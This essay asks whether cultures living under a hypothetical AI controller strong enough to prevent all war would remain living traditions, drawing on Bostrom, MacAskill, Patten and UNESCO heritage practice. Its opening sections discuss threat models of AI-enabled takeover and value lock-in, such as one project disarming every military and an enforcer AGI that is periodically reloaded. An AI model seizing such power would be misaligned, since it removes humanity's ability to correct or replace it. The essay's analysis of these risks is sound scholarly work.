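# Preserved Cultures and Living Traditions under a Stabilizing AI Controller

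## The controller, the cultures and the question

A stabilizing AI controller is a hypothetical power, either a single AI system or a group of people directing one, that is strong enough to prevent any large conflict in the world and has a standing commitment to do so. Writers on advanced AI usually ask whether such a power would be safe, just or possible at all, and less often what would happen to the cultures living under it. Those cultures might go on changing, mixing, splitting and competing as cultures always have, or the controller's protection might fix them in whatever form they had when that protection began.

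Scholars disagree about what "culture" means. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes some who use the word so broadly that it covers the sum of human experience and others who think it incoherent. As a working definition, a culture consists of the norms, beliefs, skills and practices that people learn from one another and that distinguish one group from another. *Cultural Incentive Learning*, a paper on how people acquire values, uses nearly the same definition and adds that these things vary within populations as well as between them. Variation within a population matters because people who disagree about their own customs can draw on their differences to revise them.

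A preserved culture is one that an outside authority keeps in a chosen form, by command or through incentives. The members of a living tradition pass it on, argue over it and revise it for their own reasons. The two may look alike to a visitor for a long time.

### The singleton

The usual term for a world with one power at the top is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

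Bostrom's examples of what could fill the position include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone adopted it and it was self-enforcing and coordinated behavior worldwide. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

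A singleton does not have to rule heavily either. It "need not be monolithic", in Bostrom's words, and could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go unnoticed in daily life. It might even use evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity of its population, if diversity promoted its own goals. A people could therefore not rely on the machine once their distinctness stopped being useful to it.

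Bostrom also argues that a singleton would have the advantage of being able to steer humanity away from bad evolutionary paths by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function for the population", which means changing what it takes to survive and spread. So the same definition covers both a nearly invisible guardian and a power that decides which ways of life prosper. A controller able to stop every war would have the means to do much else, even if its purpose were to keep the peace.

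No AI system or company holds such a position today. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Cotra put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how one project could pull away by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work humans do. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the system will follow, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board may gain a large enough lead to disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government even though nobody had founded one. Forethought is tentative about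 this scenario. The outcome depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it continues and how few projects control it, and a private company is the least likely to gain such power because its own government can take it over.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The estimate combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it reflects one person's considered worry and little more. It also doesn't measure the chance of peace, since a small group could control the future without caring about preventing wars among its subjects.

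### Why it could last

Past rulers had limited power to preserve their institutions because they died, their heirs wanted other things, and their officials reinterpreted the founding documents. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove all of these limits. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a dominant power wants a constitution to hold forever. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI authority over the military and the police, which by then consist largely of AIs and robots, and has them watch for anyone building forces with other loyalties. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy it. Because the working systems learn and change, it periodically reloads the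 original AGI to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle a dispute about the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Digital minds also do not age, so the same mind with the same aims could stay in power indefinitely. A global hegemon has no foreign rivals to overthrow it, and it may not have restless subjects either, since MacAskill expects that a sufficiently advanced society could choose the preferences of the AIs it creates and probably those of its children. Bostrom also thought a singleton might be perpetually stable, and the technologies he named that could make it so include surveillance and mind control, which are alarming to anyone who cares about living traditions.

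The economist Robin Hanson is unpersuaded. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are more or less immortal, yet their values change all the time, and that software never dies but does rot. The stored original is a fair reply to the point about rot, because a controller could use a faithful copy to check on itself, somewhat as a nation might if it could call back its founders to check on its judges. But Hanson also questions whether an AI's values form a separate module that stays fixed while the rest of the system learns, and he thinks it unlikely that one AI would leap so far ahead of everyone else. The stored original doesn't answer either doubt. Even a perfect copy would also have to apply an old text to situations its authors never imagined, so its rulings could change even if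 its goals did not.

MacAskill is worried about lock-in, a state in which certain values or institutions can be changed only with great difficulty or not at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it more exactly, saying that a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. "Global value lock-in" happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was once possible, and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. MacAskill prefers this wording because it covers cases that the everyday sense of the word misses, such as rulers who could change course but never will, or a society that cycles forever between boom and bust.

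A controller with unchanging aims and no rivals would meet this definition of lock-in almost automatically, even if the villages under its protection kept arguing about religion, marriage and prices. Lock-in of the controller's values and lock-in of the villagers' values are separate conditions, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other.

### Peace, fixed institutions and fixed values

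Much of the confusion about a "stable" future arises because the word has several meanings. It can mean peace, the absence of large-scale violence. It can mean fixed institutions, with the same laws, borders and offices from one century to the next. Or it can mean fixed values, the same convictions about what is good, what is sacred and what people owe each other. The controller is committed to peace. The question is whether peace kept by such a power would also fix institutions and values.

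Peace, lasting institutions and lasting values are different things, and having one does not by definition mean having the others. The US Constitution has lasted through a civil war, so institutions can endure without peace, and MacAskill says the liberal values written into it persisted "in modified but recognisable form". Values can also outlive institutions. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI developers should aim for, cites research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago.

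The same paper warns against treating institutions and values as independent. Institutions set people's daily incentives, values affect how well institutions work, and each helps the other persist. A controller that froze laws and borders to keep order would therefore also put pressure on values, though it would not necessarily freeze them.

A commitment to peace might also grow over time. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure its power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. The scope of control can widen too. MacAskill writes that even minimal moral norms "could inexorably lead to more thoroughgoing lock-in over time". He does not spell out how, but a controller that must prevent wars might begin by monitoring who is recruiting for one, and then monitor what the recruiters preach.

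A permanent guarantee of peace is itself a form of lock-in, so its timing is a further difficulty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty about the future. A ban on war might be such a deal, because a state that already knows it would win has less reason to sign. The paper is responding to the view, which it says many people hold, that humanity should put off long-lasting agreements until it knows more and has reflected longer.

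### How cultures change

Researchers in cultural evolution study changes in what a population learns and does. Most start from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition, quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, of culture as information that can affect people's behavior and that they acquire from others by teaching, imitation and other social means. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions laws, gossip, technology, scientific theories, etiquette and feeding habits as examples.

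This section relies mainly on three ideas from biology. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* lists them as variation, heredity and differential fitness, with social learning taking the place of genes. In a culture, this means that people do things differently, learn from one another, and some ways of doing things spread more than others.

The habit of removing one's shoes at the front door shows how variation, transmission and selection can change a culture. Some households in a town do it and others do not (variation). Children learn it from their parents and guests from their hosts (transmission). If the floors stay cleaner, or if widely admired people happen to do it, more visitors may adopt the habit than drop it (selection). After thirty years, most of the town could be removing their shoes, without anyone having planned the change or died to bring it about. Richerson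 and Boyd allow for selection in which people with harmful beliefs die early, but they also count social prominence, since people imitate those who do well.

Some researchers find this picture too mechanical. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (2016), Morin argues that people transform culture as they pass it on, and that they pass it on through argument and selective trust as much as by copying. A child who has heard that the rule is about mud may decide that it does not apply in dry weather. The disagreement affects what a controller would have to leave alone. Letting people see and imitate one another might be enough if traditions were passed on by copying alone, but if they also depend on argument, people must be free to say that a rule is wrong.

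Selection does not favor what is morally better, either. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that a society's higher birth rate or faster growth is not a sign that it is morally superior, and he puts his hopes in reason, reflection and empathy.

Four processes carry most of what happens to cultures over time:

- **Change** within a culture, when members invent new variants or revise old ones.
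- **Contact**, when variants pass from one culture to another.
- **Splitting**, when one group becomes two, each claiming to continue the old tradition or to improve on it.
- **Competition**, when the norms of some groups spread at the expense of others, by conquest or by quieter means such as migration, population growth and imitation.

A controller could affect each kind of cultural change differently. It might favor new recipes, tolerate borrowed music, and treat a church's split over who owns the buildings as a risk to stability.

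### A reason for values to change

In the past, war was one of the things that changed people's values. In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill argues that if a single value system became dominant across the globe, the "absence of conflict and competition would remove one reason for change in values". His 2025 essay extends the point to any worldwide institution, dictatorial or not, because it would have no outside competitor pushing it to change. MacAskill nonetheless accepts that some institutions may have to be locked in to prevent something worse. Hanson fears the central power more than the competition, and has since argued that norms drift into error when selection stops correcting them.

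One qualification is that war also destroys variety. MacAskill's examples include the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and helped to wipe out their faith across Europe by 1350. A medieval controller would have stopped the crusade, and Cathars might still exist today, though we can't know what they would believe.

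The other difficulty is that MacAskill's sentence covers both conflict and competition, while a commitment to peace rules out only conflict. Bostrom lists what can happen to a state that stagnates in a world of many states. Rivals may overtake it or invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology may spread into it, and a more flourishing society may inspire its reformers. He thinks a bad singleton would lose all these correctives, while a good one might deliberately keep different societies going to retain some of them. A ban on war alone would remove only invasion. If armies can no longer overturn a people's way of life, are argument, imitation, migration and new generations enough to keep its values open to revision? And would a power charged with keeping the peace allow these influences to operate?

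## When a changed culture is still the same culture

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Culture* distinguishes two meanings of "preserving a culture." It can mean keeping a group in existence as a distinct group, or keeping the practices and values that people consider central to the group at a particular moment. For example, the first could mean that there are still Bretons in 2200, and the second that Breton weddings stay as they were in 1890. These goals conflict once Bretons decide to marry differently, and a controller ordered to preserve Breton culture would have to choose between them.

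If enough members changed their minds, a living tradition would change with them, whereas in a preserved culture the outside authority would act to restore the form it had chosen. This difference defines the two terms and does not depend on a custom's age or how fast it changes, so a ten-year-old custom can be preserved and a thousand-year-old one can be living.

### Waldron's snapshot

In 1992 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people who set out to preserve a culture usually take a favored snapshot of it and insist that this version must survive, whatever happens to the surrounding economy, politics and neighbors. Somebody has to choose the date of the snapshot. One of the Lakota in 1650, before they had horses, would look little like one from 1850, when they hunted and fought on horseback, and there is no neutral reason to call either the real culture.

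Waldron also argues that protecting a favored version of a culture cripples the means, such as warfare, commerce and amalgamation, by which societies adjust to the outside world. A controller removes warfare by definition. If it also shielded a people from trade and mixing, they would have hardly any way left to adapt.

Waldron's *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* takes its picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie. Waldron imagines a San Franciscan of Irish descent who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practices Buddhist meditation, and he doubts that such a person needs to belong to any one culture to lead a meaningful life. He also warns that communities in the real world "do not come ready-packaged".

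Few defenders of minority cultures ask for them to be kept unchanged. Cultural Survival, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, rejects the idea that anyone can or should freeze a culture, and sees a greater danger in vibrant cultures being forced out of existence. So Waldron's argument doesn't apply to many of the people he disagrees with. It may apply better to a controller, because an official, human or artificial, who must check whether a culture is intact will find a fixed description much easier to enforce than a changing one.

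### Kymlicka's reply

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a given time. The character consists of the norms, values and institutions its members have, and it can change completely while the culture continues to exist. Kymlicka drew this distinction in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), the book Waldron was criticizing, and returned to it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), where he answers Waldron.

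Kymlicka's example is the Quiet Revolution in Quebec. Until about 1960 the Catholic Church ran most of French Quebec's schools and hospitals and had great authority over family life. Within little more than a decade the province had taken over the schools and hospitals, and church attendance and birth rates had fallen steeply. French Quebecers still saw themselves as the same people, and many became more nationalist. In Kymlicka's view, the culture survived even though its character changed. He calls it "right and proper" for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, but he objects when outsiders' choices threaten its survival.

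Kymlicka cares about a culture's existence because he regards a culture as a "context of choice". Patten, in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Case for Supporting National Cultures*, finds two ideas in this phrase. A culture gives options their meaning, and it makes them available. For example, people who believe that Sunday is for rest can live by that belief only where working life permits it. Patten doubts that Kymlicka's case for minority rights succeeds in its present form. Still, the two ideas help explain what would be wrong with a culture kept for display, where young people might know exactly what a harvest dance means but have no way to live as farmers.

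The Quebec example is less clear-cut than it looks, since some devout Quebecers did think that their culture was dying. The break was also less sudden than the usual story has it, because priests and Catholic intellectuals helped bring the changes about, and French Canada had had anticlerical liberals since the nineteenth century. But the larger problem with Kymlicka's reply is that he says little about what a culture's existence consists of, apart from its character. Quebec kept the French language while its religion, schools and families changed, but keeping a language doesn't seem necessary for a culture to survive. Most Irish people now grow up speaking English, and few would say that Irish culture ended when they began to.

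### Patten's social lineage account

The Princeton political theorist Alan Patten gives the fullest answer in *Rethinking Culture* (2011). He starts from a problem that critics call essentialism, which is defining a group by traits that all its members and nobody else have. No list of beliefs or values fits any real culture this way, because some members will reject an item on the list and some outsiders will accept it. A looser rule, under which a person needs only most of the items, also fails, because any threshold low enough to include every member will admit some outsiders.

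Defining a culture by its traits also makes every deep change look like the end of that culture. So Patten considers a suggestion he finds in Kymlicka, that a culture continues when its members choose the changes and disappears when outsiders impose them. He rejects it because members' own choices can also end a culture. His example, taken from the biologist John Terborgh, is Misael, a legendary archer from the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon. Misael moved his family to Boca Manu, a Spanish-speaking river port, because the school there was better than the one in his village. Nobody in Boca Manu needed an archer, and he had to take menial work. Nobody forced him to move, but if most Machiguenga families did the same, their culture would be gone in a generation or two.

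Terborgh thought the Machiguenga were losing something when they abandoned their skills and ways of thinking. Two critics, Yu and Shepard, answered that the Machiguenga had been changing all along, through their dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries and the rubber and oil companies. Patten accepts the criticism but shares the intuition that something was ending. He argues that the Machiguenga lost control over the upbringing of Misael's children. Machiguenga adults and other Machiguenga children had shaped them in the village, but in the town their teachers, most of their classmates and eventually their employers would not be Machiguenga.

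Patten builds his social lineage account from this. In this account, a culture continues as long as its existing members control the socialization of newcomers, mainly children, through families, schools, workplaces, media and language. A distinct culture is what people share when they have grown up under common formative conditions that differ from other people's. Its content may vary, and members may rebel against all of it. Quebec's culture easily counts as continuous, because French-speaking Quebecers raised the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation raised the next.

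Patten compares this with the way many biologists define a species, as a line of descent that breeds separately from other lines, without any list of essential traits. He says that continuing something is a weaker relation than being identical to it. French and French-Canadian culture in 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, but they were not the same culture, so they can't both have been identical to it.

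Patten's test for who controls a school needs correcting. Patten says that members of a culture control a school if they hold most of the key positions in it "and/or" if a significant number of the pupils come from the culture's families. The second condition alone would make a residential school full of Indigenous children an Indigenous institution, even if the government had taken them from their parents and employed only outsiders to teach them. Patten himself describes such schools as an especially brutal way to extinguish a culture, so control must depend more on who makes the decisions than on who attends. Under the corrected test, a controller that offered every village excellent free schools would still break the line of descent if its own tutors decided how to raise the children, even if they taught every old song perfectly.

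### A culture that has changed everything

Imagine an island people over three hundred years. The first generation gives up its gods. The next starts to marry for love instead of by arrangement, and a later one leaves fishing for accountancy. The islanders teach their children a useful second language and eventually stop using the first. Throughout, island parents and teachers raise the children. By the end, nothing a visitor could have recorded in the first year remains.

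On Patten's account, the culture has continued. That seems right in one respect, because the culture doesn't appear to end at any point in the story. Each generation argued with parents it knew and changed what it had received from them. The islanders in the story's last year can also trace how they came to be as they are through their own ancestors' decisions.

But an islander from the first year, shown the result, might reasonably say that everything she loved was gone. Patten could agree with her. He distinguishes change from disappearance, but he doesn't claim that whatever continues will be worth having, or that the ancestors would have wanted it. An unbroken line of teachers is no substitute for a particular song or god that someone values. The lineage account answers Waldron's objection, because it shows that one can protect a culture's members' control over upbringing instead of keeping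 its content as it was at one moment, but it offers nothing to people who wanted that content kept.

Continuity also doesn't make a tradition a living one. Suppose a council of elders runs the island's schools, punishes every innovation and teaches exactly what its predecessors taught. The culture continues because members control the socialization of children, but most members have no say in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Phillips has raised a worry of this kind about Patten's view, that those who control socialization may enforce norms most members would reject if they were free to.

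### Habermas and the conservation of species

Patten uses species to explain what a culture is. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas denied that cultures can be conserved the way species are. He made this argument in "Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State", an early 1990s essay responding to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor had defended Quebec's language laws partly because they aimed at the survival of a French-speaking community, which meant making sure future generations would belong to it.

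Conservationists can preserve a species without the animals' consent, but Habermas argued that a cultural heritage lasts only if the people it has shaped are convinced to take it up and carry it on. A state can make this possible, for instance by protecting a minority's schools and associations, but it cannot guarantee that it will happen. To guarantee survival, the state would have to take away young people's freedom to reject the heritage, and without that freedom they would not really be taking it up.

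Most children who ever lived had no practical chance to refuse the way of life they were born into, and their traditions lasted for centuries. Habermas's claim doesn't cover these cases, because he limits it to reflexive cultures, whose members know of other ways to live and can compare them with their own. Waldron's *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to make a similar distinction, arguing that once people know how other societies do things, attempts to revive the unquestioned authority of tribal custom are futile and inauthentic. In a connected world nearly every culture would be reflexive, and a controller could restore the older condition only by keeping people ignorant of one another.

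Even philosophers who value cultures more highly than Waldron does tend to keep the right to refuse. Courtois (2008) argues in *A Liberal Defence of the Intrinsic Value of Cultures* that cultures have worth in themselves, not merely as a means to choice, but only so far as they contribute to their members' well-being and autonomy. He concludes that people must be free to transform their heritage and even abandon it.

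People who are free to refuse a tradition are also free to keep it. Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, defends people who keep up a practice so that their group will go on existing against the charge of inauthenticity. He finds their effort permissible and even praiseworthy, and thinks it can become a duty as part of resistance to colonialism or racism. A woman who learns her grandmother's language to help it survive, because only forty speakers are left, is saying yes to it in Habermas's sense. Unlike a village under orders, she makes the decision herself. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, holds that legitimate preservation consists in the creative extension of inherited practices. This limit applies to her too, since she will presumably need words for things her grandmother never owned.

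### Argument and invention

The best-known definition of a living tradition comes from *After Virtue* (1981), where the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called it "an historically extended, socially embodied argument". He held that the argument is partly about what the tradition is for. The people who carry on a university, a farm or a hospital keep disagreeing about what makes a good university, good farming or good medicine. If they stop, he thought, the tradition is dying or dead. He was arguing against the conservative view, which he associated with Edmund Burke, that tradition is settled wisdom that spares people the trouble of reasoning.

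In later work MacIntyre added that a tradition can fail. Its members may meet a problem they cannot solve by their own standards, then find that a rival tradition solves it and explains why they were stuck. A reasonable member might then join the rival. If no such defeat were possible, the outcome of the argument would not matter.

MacIntyre's definition suits philosophy, law and theology better than cooking or children's games. Cooks may alter a recipe because the shop is out of cabbage, and children may change the rules of a game halfway through, without debating the purpose of the practice. A fair reading would count these changes too, as long as members' own judgments, spoken or not, affect what they hand on.

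Members can also be wrong about how old their practices are. In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, Hobsbawm described practices that claim a largely fictitious continuity with a suitable past. Hugh Trevor-Roper's chapter traces the short modern kilt to an English ironmaster working in the Highlands in the eighteenth century, and most clan tartans to the nineteenth. Hobsbawm distinguished such invented traditions, which are meant never to vary, from custom, which has to change because life does. He counted judges' wigs and robes as tradition and the work judges do as custom.

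Ranger's chapter on colonial Africa is more relevant to a controller. British officials wanted to respect African custom, so they asked what it was, wrote down the answers and enforced them. Custom had been loose and open to dispute, and people had moved between groups and renegotiated their rights to land. Writing it down turned it into rigid rules, which often favored the older men the officials had consulted. Ranger thought Europeans invented African traditions most thoroughly when they believed they were respecting them. He later qualified the word "invented" because it understated the part Africans had played. The episode is still the closest historical match to Waldron's snapshot.

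An invented tradition can still become a living one. Scots who know about the ironmaster still get married in kilts, and some have theirs made in denim. A false belief about a practice's origin is weak evidence about whether people can now revise it.

### Three tests for a living tradition

The arguments so far suggest three tests, each of which guards against a different danger.

- **Revision:** members can change the practice, and the changed version counts as theirs.
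- **Refusal:** members can decline to take part, or leave, without a penalty so heavy that they have no real choice.
- **No guarantee:** the practice will end if its members stop caring about it, and no outside power has undertaken to keep it going regardless.

Applying the revision test, which comes from MacIntyre and Scheffler, requires checking which members can do the revising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the political theorist Monique Deveaux's work on women in South African customary marriages, who accept parts of their culture and want a say in changing others. A custom that only senior men can alter is living only for them. A tradition can pass the test without being revised, as long as its members have the power to revise it. Brahmin reciters of the Vedas have passed down their texts with extraordinary accuracy, learning the lines in several different orders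 so that errors show up. They aim not to change a syllable, but that aim is their own, and they could give it up.

The refusal test comes from Habermas. A legal right to leave may be of little use to someone with no money or schooling. In some orthodox religious communities, members own property only in common, so a person who leaves takes none of it.

The third test, the no-guarantee test, adds to the second because an outside authority with enough money can keep a practice going even if everybody refuses it, by hiring replacements. It could let every family leave, fill the houses with actors or machines, and still hold the festival on the same date every year. The test allows help such as public money for a minority's newspapers or theaters, which makes survival more likely but leaves the decision with the people who might read or attend. A state can't avoid influencing cultures, as Patten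 notes of Kymlicka's work, because it has to choose languages for its courts and schools and draw boundaries somewhere. A controller would face the same choices on a larger scale.

### The Amish, Hebrew and a paid village

The Amish, Christian communities in North America known for horse-drawn buggies and plain dress, are good at revising their own rules. Each local church has its own code of conduct, the *Ordnung*, which its members review before communion, usually twice a year. Around 1910 the Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against telephones in the home, and later they allowed neighbors to share one in a small outdoor booth. They had concluded that the danger of a telephone was that it interrupted the family, and that one at the end of a lane did so less. Women vote on such matters, but only men can become ministers, so men have more power to revise the rules.

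Whether the Amish pass the refusal test is harder to judge. Young people join by asking for baptism, usually around the age of twenty, and most do. Those who leave before baptism can generally keep their family ties, while those who leave afterwards face shunning. In the 1970s some American Amish communities won the right to take their children out of school at 14 instead of 16. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that children who stayed in school longer were more likely to leave the community. The exemption protected the culture partly by making it harder to imagine or afford another life, so the Amish pass the refusal test less comfortably than their custom of adult baptism suggests. They clearly pass the no-guarantee test, because the state gave them an exemption but no promise, and each generation still has to be persuaded to join.

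Hebrew is nearly the reverse case. It stopped being anyone's mother tongue around the second or third century, though Jews went on praying, writing and sometimes trading in it. After Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Palestine in 1881, he insisted on speaking only Hebrew at home, and his son became the first native speaker in modern times. Teachers in the new settlements did more than any one family to spread the language. Those parents and teachers had grown up speaking Yiddish, Russian, Arabic and other languages, so there was a gap of well over a thousand years between native speakers of Hebrew.

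On a strict reading of the lineage account, modern Hebrew is a new language. Patten allows for revivals in his notes, observing that they usually begin with people who identify with a culture and deliberately expose themselves to its surviving speakers or, if there are none, to its texts. Either way, Hebrew easily passes the revision test. Israelis coin slang every year and ignore many of the words their official language academy recommends. Its result on the refusal test is mixed and has changed over time. In 1890 refusing was easy and nearly everyone did. In the 1920s a Tel Aviv group called the Battalion of the Defenders of the Language harassed people for speaking Yiddish. Today a Jewish child in Israel can hardly avoid learning Hebrew, just as a French child can hardly avoid learning French. A state now backs Hebrew too, but the language is secure mainly because millions of people use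 it for their own purposes, so the state is hardly guaranteeing it against their wishes.

Suppose a heritage office filmed an imaginary mountain village's harvest rite thirty years ago and now pays each household to perform it as it appears in the film. Grandmothers still teach the steps to their grandchildren, so the line of descent is intact and the culture is continuous on Patten's account. But the village fails all three tests. A household that shortens the dance loses its payment. It may decline to dance, but the payments have become most of its income. If too many families leave, the office will recruit dancers from the next valley. The rite also would not meet UNESCO's definition of living heritage, under which communities constantly recreate what they inherit.

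The money itself does no harm. Bach was paid for his cantatas, and Lutheran church music in Leipzig was still a living tradition. If the office paid the village the same sum with no conditions, people could drop the rite, double its length or set it to electric guitars, and whatever they kept would be theirs. Even under the actual contract, the rite can start to become a living tradition again. The dancers may develop private jokes about the tourists, or a way of standing that isn't in the recording, and argue about it afterwards.

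### Where the tests disagree

Whether a culture is continuous is separate from how alive it is. The village has kept its traditions without interruption, but they have little life in them. Hebrew is very much alive despite a break in its transmission. A controller that protected only continuity would approve of the village and might never have permitted Hebrew's revival.

The Amish case shows a harder conflict, between revision and refusal. If the controller required every Amish child to stay in school until 16, leaving the community would become easier, but outsiders would have taken over part of the children's upbringing against the community's own decision. If it left the schools alone, the community would keep its power to run its own affairs, but some children would grow up poorly equipped to leave. No ranking of the tests removes the conflict. Offering housing and adult education to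 people who leave can reduce it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such help as compatible with a culture's right to preserve itself, though it helps an unhappy nineteen-year-old more than it helps a fourteen-year-old who has never heard of the alternatives.

When the tests conflict, the best guide to whether a tradition is alive is whether its members can still revise it, because a tradition fossilizes when they lose that ability. The ability to refuse is better understood as a protection for the individual. Many traditions that made leaving difficult have been unjust but still very much alive.

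### Slow change is not fossilization

A culture that changes little may be fossilized, meaning its members have lost the power to change it, or its members may keep considering changes and rejecting most of them. Amish buggies would look much the same in either case, but the record of decisions would differ. Amish churches have a procedure for considering new devices and have sometimes accepted them, and neighboring churches with similar beliefs have reached different decisions about the same device. This variation is good evidence that the outcome was open, because one would expect the same decision everywhere if it were made by an outside power or by rules that no one could change.

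Fast change can be just as misleading. The heritage office might decide that visitors were getting bored and order new costumes every spring, a shorter program and a drone show. The village would change faster than any Amish settlement, but its inhabitants would have decided none of it. To distinguish a tradition that changes slowly from one that can no longer change, a controller would have to find out who last proposed a change, who had the right to accept or reject it, and whether they could actually have accepted it.

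## What heritage protection does to a practice

Governments have spent more than twenty years trying to protect traditions without freezing them, most of them under UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003), a treaty that covers customs, crafts and performances rather than buildings and monuments. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, means well and has almost no power to compel anyone. Its record is useful evidence about a controller because, where its protection has harmed a tradition, malice and force are unlikely to be the explanation.

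### The 2003 Convention

The treaty defines intangible cultural heritage as the practices, knowledge and skills that communities recognize as part of their heritage, along with the associated objects and places. It describes this heritage as "constantly recreated" by the groups that hand it down, as their surroundings and history change. It defines safeguarding as measures to keep the heritage viable, such as research, recording, teaching and revival. Neither definition requires a dance or recipe to keep its present form.

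The drafters also avoided the word "authenticity". UNESCO's older World Heritage Convention (1972) applies a test of authenticity to buildings and sites. Assessors have largely used it to judge how much of the original material remains, but a song has no original material. *Kutiyattam, Heritage, and the Dynamics of Culture*, Lowthorp's article on a theater tradition in southern India, quotes a 2004 UNESCO declaration that the term is "not relevant" to intangible heritage. A UNESCO body later asked governments to keep the word out of their nominations.

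The treaty limits its coverage to heritage that is compatible with human rights, mutual respect among communities and sustainable development. A practice outside these limits cannot be listed, but the treaty does not ban it. Losing a listing can have little effect. In December 2019 UNESCO's committee removed the carnival of Aalst, Belgium, from its list because of floats with antisemitic caricatures. The mayor had already renounced the listing, and similar caricatures appeared in the parade the following February. A controller that enforced the same limits would presumably do more than remove a practice from a list.

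Each government that joins must draw up and update inventories of the heritage on its territory. It must also try to set up bodies to look after this heritage and to involve the communities as widely as possible. Governments, not the communities, nominate practices for two international lists, one for heritage in urgent need of safeguarding and the other, the Representative List, to make heritage more visible. Governments much prefer the Representative List. At the committee's latest session, which ended in Xiamen, China, on December 5, 2026, 56 of the 60 inscriptions were additions to the Representative List and three were additions to the urgent list, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026). The lists now hold 903 "elements", as UNESCO calls listed practices, in 161 countries. An element need not be old. This year's additions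 include Singeli, a very fast electronic dance music that came out of Dar es Salaam in the 2000s.

### From practice to heritage

On paper, the treaty accepts nearly all the requirements described in the last section for anyone who wants traditions to stay alive. Its critics worry more about what happens once officials start calling a practice heritage.

In *Theorizing Heritage*, an early account of this, the folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett (1995) argued that people make heritage in the present out of material from the past, rather than finding or losing it. A way of life that can no longer support itself gets a "second life" as an exhibit of itself, and the festivals, museums, dance troupes and school courses that exhibit it produce something new. She insisted that the new thing need not be fake. Some people still prefer the first life. The Hasidic Jews she worked among looked down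 on the idea of studying their Purim plays as folklore, because to them the plays were part of their faith, and only an unbeliever would see them as anything else.

Scholars call heritage "metacultural", meaning that it is culture about culture. When villagers perform their harvest dance on a stage under a banner with the village's name, they are also telling an audience who they are. In a later essay on UNESCO's lists, Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argued that valuing and regulating a practice as heritage changes people's relation to it.

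In *Intangible Heritage as a Festival; or, Folklorization Revisited*, the Icelandic folklorist Valdimar Hafstein (2018) explains how protection under the 2003 treaty changes a practice, starting with who manages it. Once a practice is heritage, somebody has to manage it, so officials create committees, centers and associations, which take over responsibilities that many people used to share informally. In Hongtong, in northern China, local people had kept up a custom of visiting "sacred relatives", but a new safeguarding center took over much of the running of it.

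These organizations then tend to put the practice on display, through festivals, contests, exhibitions and books. Shows for strangers run on a timetable, so the practice usually becomes shorter and easier to move. In Galichnik, in Macedonia, a village wedding that once took up to eight days is now a two-day staged event with thousands of spectators. Shamans from Cheju Island, in South Korea, whose rite UNESCO listed in 2009, had to fit one performance into twenty minutes. One of them compared this to cutting *Romeo and Juliet* down to "Oh Romeo!" and "Oh Juliet!" When performers from the Jemaa el-Fna market in Marrakech appeared in a Paris park in 1999, tax rules prevented the herbalists from selling their remedies, so they pretended to sell them to people who did not intend to buy.

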